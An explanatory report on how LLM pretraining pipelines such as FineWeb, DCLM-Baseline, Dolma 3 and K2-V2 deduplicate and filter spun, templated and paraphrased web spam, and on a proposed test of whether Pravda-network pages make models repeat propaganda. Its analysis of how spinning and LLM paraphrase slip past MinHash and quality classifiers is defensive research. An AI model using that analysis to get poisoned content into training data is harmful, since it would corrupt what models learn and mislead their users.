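A developer could determine whether training on the Pravda network's pages leads a model to repeat the network's claims by training two otherwise identical models, one with the pages and one without, and asking both about the claims with search switched off. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) already describes the necessary filter, which excluded Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from an open model's training data. For answers that rely on search, a record of the pages the chatbot retrieved would show which sites it used.

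## How well current cleaning pipelines cope

Pipeline developers test a cleaning step by changing it, training otherwise identical models on the resulting data, and comparing benchmark scores. This shows whether the step improves the model, but not how much spun or templated spam it removes, because nobody labelled the spam beforehand.

### What six pipelines remove

MinHash is the most common tool for finding near-duplicates. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3, Olmo 3 and DeepMind's Gopher among the models whose developers used it. These developers applied it with widely varying settings and scope, and some developers use other methods.

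The table compares six pipelines. Three produced FineWeb, Dolma 3 (the corpus used to train Olmo 3) and the training data for K2-V2. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a fourth, which produced the multilingual successor to FineWeb. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fifth, which produced DCLM-Baseline, a web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens. The sixth is MixMinMatch, the method Alrashed and Orabona used to combine existing Arabic, Turkish and Hindi corpora.

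| Pipeline | Text compared | Rule for a match | Scope | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 5-word shingles | MinHash, aimed at 75% similarity | Each crawl separately | 44% of tokens |
| FineWeb2 | 5-word shingles | Same as FineWeb | All crawls, by language | Differs by language |
| DCLM-Baseline | 13-word runs | At least 80% of runs have occurred before | 100 separate parts | 40% of tokens in a test on 341 billion |
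| Dolma 3 | Whole texts, then shingles, then long passages | Identical text, then checked Jaccard similarity, then repeats of 500 bytes | All crawls, then 32 parts, then 57 parts | 67% of documents, then 23%, then 14% of bytes |
| K2-V2 | Whole texts, then 13-word shingles | Identical text, then MinHash modelled on SlimPajama (0.8) | All crawls and curated sources | 17% of documents, then about 84% |
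| MixMinMatch | 5-character shingles | Estimated similarity of 0.8 | All sources in a language | 41–45% of tokens |

The 84% figure for K2-V2 is an estimate based on two counts in *K2-V2*. About 40.2 billion documents remained after exact copies were removed, and the finished web corpus has 6.4 billion.

The shares of text removed are hard to compare, partly because a larger pool contains more copies of each page. When Li and colleagues ran the same filter on pools of different sizes, it removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion.

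The choice of detection method matters even more. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) reported that SimHash flagged 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates, while a search for shared substrings flagged 21.67% of bytes. SimHash compares the vocabulary of whole pages, so it overlooks a long passage that recurs on otherwise different pages. A low removal rate is therefore weak evidence that a corpus contains little repetition.

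A strict final check can also cancel the benefit of a lenient search. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a Somali corpus whose developers used 16 bands of 4 hashes. These settings select nearly two thirds of the pairs with a similarity of 0.5 as candidate duplicates, but the pipeline then rejects every candidate pair below 0.8. The pipeline removed 10.6% of documents.

### Deduplicating across crawls

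The FineWeb developers got a better model by deduplicating each web crawl separately than by deduplicating all 96 together, although they had initially assumed that removing more copies would help. They tested each version by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. They first ran MinHash on all the crawls together, starting with the newest and comparing each older crawl with those already processed. This left only 4 trillion of 36 trillion tokens, and according to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the resulting model scored little better than one trained on text with no deduplication. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a model that matched one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong public corpus.

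To find out why, they looked at a crawl from late 2013, which had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that survived and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages than the removed text.

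This happened because a page that stays online for years appears in many crawls, and the procedure kept only its newest copy. The old crawl therefore retained only text that no later crawl had captured in a similar form. This would include short-lived spun pages, since MinHash rarely matches them to other versions. If such pages made up 2% of a crawl and all survived while deduplication removed 90% of the text, they would make up 20% of what remained.

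Gentler forms of deduplication across crawls also failed. Starting from the 20-trillion-token version, the developers separately tried keeping one page per web address, which removed 71.5% of tokens, and one copy of each line, which removed 77.8%. They also tried two variants of the line method. All four methods made the models worse. The developers suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that thinning out small clusters can do harm.

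The experiment was too small to show the full effect of keeping copies. A sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of 20 trillion, so a page with one copy in each of 100 crawls would appear in the sample 1.75 times on average. A model trained on the whole corpus would process all 100 copies. The developers ran a simulation to illustrate this problem, which applies equally to spun campaigns.

Later pipelines handled old crawls in several ways:

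- *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) describes a mathematics corpus whose developers followed FineWeb's method and then compared neighbouring crawls. This reduced 9.5 billion pages to 5.4 billion. Removing repeated web addresses within each year left 3.9 billion.
- *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that compared all its pages and kept the newest copy. Fewer than 20% of pages from around 2020 survived.
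- The developers of FineWeb2, K2-V2 and Olmo 3 removed copies across crawls and then deliberately repeated selected pages.

*FineWeb2* reports that removing duplicates across crawls generally improved models, although some languages gained little or nothing. Repeating selected pages afterwards helped even in those languages. The damage reported for FineWeb may therefore come less from deduplication itself than from giving every surviving page the same weight.

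Models trained on DCLM-Baseline did better than those trained on other open datasets, even though the corpus contains many copies. Its developers deduplicated it in 100 separate parts, so a page could survive once in each. When Li and colleagues ran MinHash on the finished corpus as a whole, it marked 85% of the documents for removal. But DCLM-Baseline was also strictly filtered for quality, so its success does not show that the copies were harmless.

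### MinHash and Bloom filters

Li and colleagues used a Bloom filter, the compact record of text already processed, to find near-duplicates. For each page, the software works as follows:

1. It splits the page into paragraphs and skips any shorter than 13 words.
2. It looks up every run of 13 words in the filter.
3. If more than 80% of a paragraph's runs are already there, it deletes the paragraph. Otherwise it adds the new runs to the filter.
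4. If more than 80% of the runs on the whole page were already there, it deletes the page.

They compared this method with MinHash followed by a suffix array, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens. The CORE score is an average over 22 tasks, adjusted so that random guessing scores 0.

| Method | Tokens available, trillions | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash and suffix array | 3.2 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
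| Bloom filter, paragraphs of at least 20 words | 3.9 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
| Bloom filter, paragraphs of at least 13 words | 3.8 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
| Bloom filter, paragraphs of at least 5 words | 3.9 | 44.5 | 32.5 |

The 13-word version practically matched MinHash and was easier to run on large collections. The 5-word version did much worse on MMLU. One likely reason is that it deletes short lines that many good pages share, such as "1 stick of butter" in a recipe. The 5-word run also split the data into more parts, but it still did worse in a smaller test with the same number of parts, at 26.3 against 28.7. Removing very short repeated passages to get rid of spam could therefore damage useful pages.

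A test on smaller models shows how noisy such comparisons are. The CORE score was 24.7 with no deduplication, 26.0 after removing exact copies, 25.6 with MinHash, and only 25.0 with both. If each step helps on its own, combining them should not erase most of the gain, so a difference of one point may be noise.

Comparing each page with all earlier text helps against light spinning. Suppose a spinner replaces 5% of words at random, choosing among three equally likely alternatives for each. After about 200 earlier copies, 80% of a new copy's 13-word runs are already in the filter. MinHash with FineWeb's settings would match two such copies only 1.6% of the time.

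Splitting the corpus into 100 parts removes much of this advantage, because a campaign of 1,000 copies then puts only about ten in each part. After ten copies, the filter recognizes about 54% of a new one. Heavier spinning also weakens the filter. With a quarter of the words replaced, it would recognize only about 18% of a new copy, even after processing 1,000 others in the same part.

Comment spam may be a better target. The nine-slot comment that praises a blog and its design has about 40 words, and a run of 13 words covers only a few slots, so each run has at most a few hundred versions. After processing several thousand of these comments, the filter would match most runs and could delete the comment without deleting the article above it. Li and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if text extraction had put the comment in its own paragraph.

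Memory limits how much text one filter can cover. Li and colleagues estimate that a filter for a trillion tokens would need 6.5 terabytes of memory to avoid nearly all false matches. Accepting a 1% false-match rate for each run cuts this to about 1.1 terabytes. A page is still very unlikely to be removed by mistake, because many of its runs would have to match falsely.

### When a high copy count is a good sign

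*Olmo 3* calls a higher number of copies a weak signal of higher quality. A useful page may stay online long enough for many crawls to capture it over the years, and other sites may reprint it, but a spammer can also post thousands of copies of a page in a day.

K2-V2's developers used copy counts to decide how often to repeat a page after deduplication. A page with 2 to 5 copies appears 3 times in training, one with 6 to 100 appears 5 times, one with 101 to 1,000 appears 8 times, and one with more than 1,000 appears 10 times. The developers chose these numbers using judgement and small experiments.

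Repetition on this scale can undo the deduplication of a partly detected spam campaign. Suppose a spammer posts 1,000 spun pages, and MinHash finds 100 groups of three and no other matches. Deduplication leaves 800 pages, one from each group and the 700 that weren't matched. Including each of the 100 three times in the training data brings the total back to 1,000. Large clusters matter less, because pages with more than 100 copies make up only about 0.4% of K2-V2's training mix.

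*FineWeb2* criticizes these weights for favouring the most copied pages. It recorded how many copies each page had and measured what share of the pages at each count failed its quality filters. For French, the filters removed a larger share than average of both the pages with no copies and the 0.1% of pages with the most copies. Most of the other languages checked had a similar pattern, and results from models trained on pages with different copy counts were largely consistent with it. *FineWeb2* repeated pages ten times at the copy count with the lowest removal rate, and did not repeat pages at any count with an above-average rate.

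Neither scheme would help against a perfectly spun campaign. Each page would have a count of one, as nearly every page of FineWeb2's Slovak content farm did, so it would stay in the corpus without extra repetition.

A copy count would be more informative if it separated repeat crawls of one page from pages on different sites. One page captured in 50 crawls and 50 pages posted on different sites in a day both have a copy count of 50. The spun campaigns on wikis were usually short and spread over several sites. Corpus developers could distinguish these cases using the web address and crawl date they have for each page. But a news agency's story also appears on many sites at once, so they would still need another test before deleting the group.

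Alrashed and Orabona instead count how many existing corpora contain a page, ignoring extra copies within the same corpus. They reason that a page kept by several teams, each with its own filters, is more likely to be good. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and averaged their benchmark scores, again scaled so that random guessing scores 0.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora, deduplicated | Pages in at least two corpora |
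|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

Agreement clearly improved on ordinary deduplication only in Arabic. The best single Arabic corpus, ArabicWeb24, fits the theory poorly, because 93.8% of its pages survived deduplication against the others. Alrashed and Orabona conclude that agreement is a sufficient sign of quality but not a necessary one.

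Even "sufficient" seems too strong for spam. Most of these corpora draw on Common Crawl, so two of them can contain the same spun page because both sets of filters missed it. The corpora are not fully independent either. The largest Arabic overlap, 9.16 billion tokens, is between the multilingual C4 and CulturaX, which was built partly from C4.

### Filters that judge one page at a time

When deduplication misses a spun page, other filters can still remove it if the page looks bad by itself. The FineWeb developers compared over 50 statistics on good and poor versions of the 2013 crawl, then chose three simple rules. A page fails if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.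 They should catch crude spam such as keyword lists, but probably not spun articles, which have ordinary sentences and paragraphs.

Blocklists help against known spam sites but do little about spam on an ordinary blog or wiki. *Olmo 3* also describes a rule that deletes pages containing common spam phrases. This rule could catch a template whose fixed wording includes a listed phrase, but it could miss spun text because a spinner may replace a word in the phrase.

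A perplexity filter keeps text to which a language model assigns high probability. Suppose a spinner replaces a quarter of the words with synonyms that are ten times less probable in context. The average loss rises by 0.25 × ln 10 = 0.58, so perplexity rises by a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. This could be enough for the filter to reject the page. If the spinner replaces only 5% of words, perplexity rises by about 12%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between writers. A language model's fluent rewrite may even have lower perplexity than the original.

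Li and colleagues compared several quality filters on models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter added to the basic rules | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank, a measure based on links | 26.1 |
| SemDeDup | 27.1 |
| Classifier using embeddings | 27.2 |
| A language model's judgement of usefulness | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best filter, fastText, is a simple classifier that works from words and short sequences of words. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish examples of good text from random web pages, and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. The good examples were popular explanations from a Reddit forum and entries from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly generated by language models.

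This choice could help spammers. A classifier trained to give high scores to clear explanations and chatbot-like answers may also give a high score to an article rewritten by a language model. It does not check whether the article is true or whether other versions exist. Crude spinning is more likely to lower the score, because odd synonyms produce word combinations that are rare in the good examples. The experiment measured only benchmark scores, so it did not test either prediction.

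Classifiers that select educational text can also miss spun text. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a small classifier to predict those scores. They kept pages with a score of at least 3, about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The classifier gives higher scores to subjects such as history and education than to business, travel and real estate, so it probably removes many templated advertisements for local services but would be less likely to remove a spun encyclopedia article.

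The few tests on actual spam and machine-written pages give mixed results. Filters removed most of the ordinary comments that Graf and colleagues tested and most of the maze pages meant to trap crawlers, but they let through the Slovak farm and pages from many machine-written sites. None of these tests compared a spun page with its original, so they don't show how much the spinning itself changes the score.

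Compute is not the main obstacle to using a classifier. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, or 120 hours per 300 billion tokens. Alrashed and Orabona give a much higher estimate for scoring 300 billion tokens with a model, about 8,000 GPU hours.

### How each kind of copy fares

Exact copies are the easiest to remove, and most of those that remain are there because developers looked for duplicates only within parts of a corpus. A page can therefore survive once in each FineWeb crawl or once in each part of DCLM-Baseline. Exact matching also misses pages that differ slightly. *Dolma* (2024) reports that developers of the first version of the Dolma corpus removed 53.2% of documents by matching web addresses, then 14.9% of the rest as exact copies, and then repeated paragraphs. Li and colleagues found that MinHash would still have removed 36% of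 the non-empty documents in the finished corpus.

Current pipelines can catch lightly edited copies if the edits are few or close together. A changed title or footer leaves most shingles intact, but FineWeb's settings miss most pairs even when a spinner replaces only 5% of the words. K2-V2's 13-word shingles break even more easily.

How well pipelines remove templated text depends on the template's layout. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, MinHash removes most of the largest clusters, including common spam, even when developers process a corpus in parts. That is plausible for long pages with a few short slots. Dolma 3's substring removal can also delete a short slot between two long repeated passages, because it merges passages that lie close together. Short templates with scattered slots often escape both methods. Large clusters of templated pages remained after MinHash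 in the CuraWeb pipeline, so the problem is common even outside spam.

Synonym spinning gets past deduplication in all six pipelines once it changes about one word in four. Perplexity filters and classifiers probably remove much of the clumsiest spun text, but they score each page separately, so 1,000 passable versions of an article can all stay in the training data. Embeddings are better suited to finding these versions, but none of the six pipelines uses them for deduplication.

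Current pipelines are least likely to catch full paraphrases by a language model. These share too few shingles with the original for MinHash to match them, and their fluent wording may raise their quality scores. A developer could look for them with embeddings and then check the matches with a language model, but would still have to decide which ones to delete, since an accurate explanation in new words may be worth keeping and the hundredth version of a thin article probably is not.
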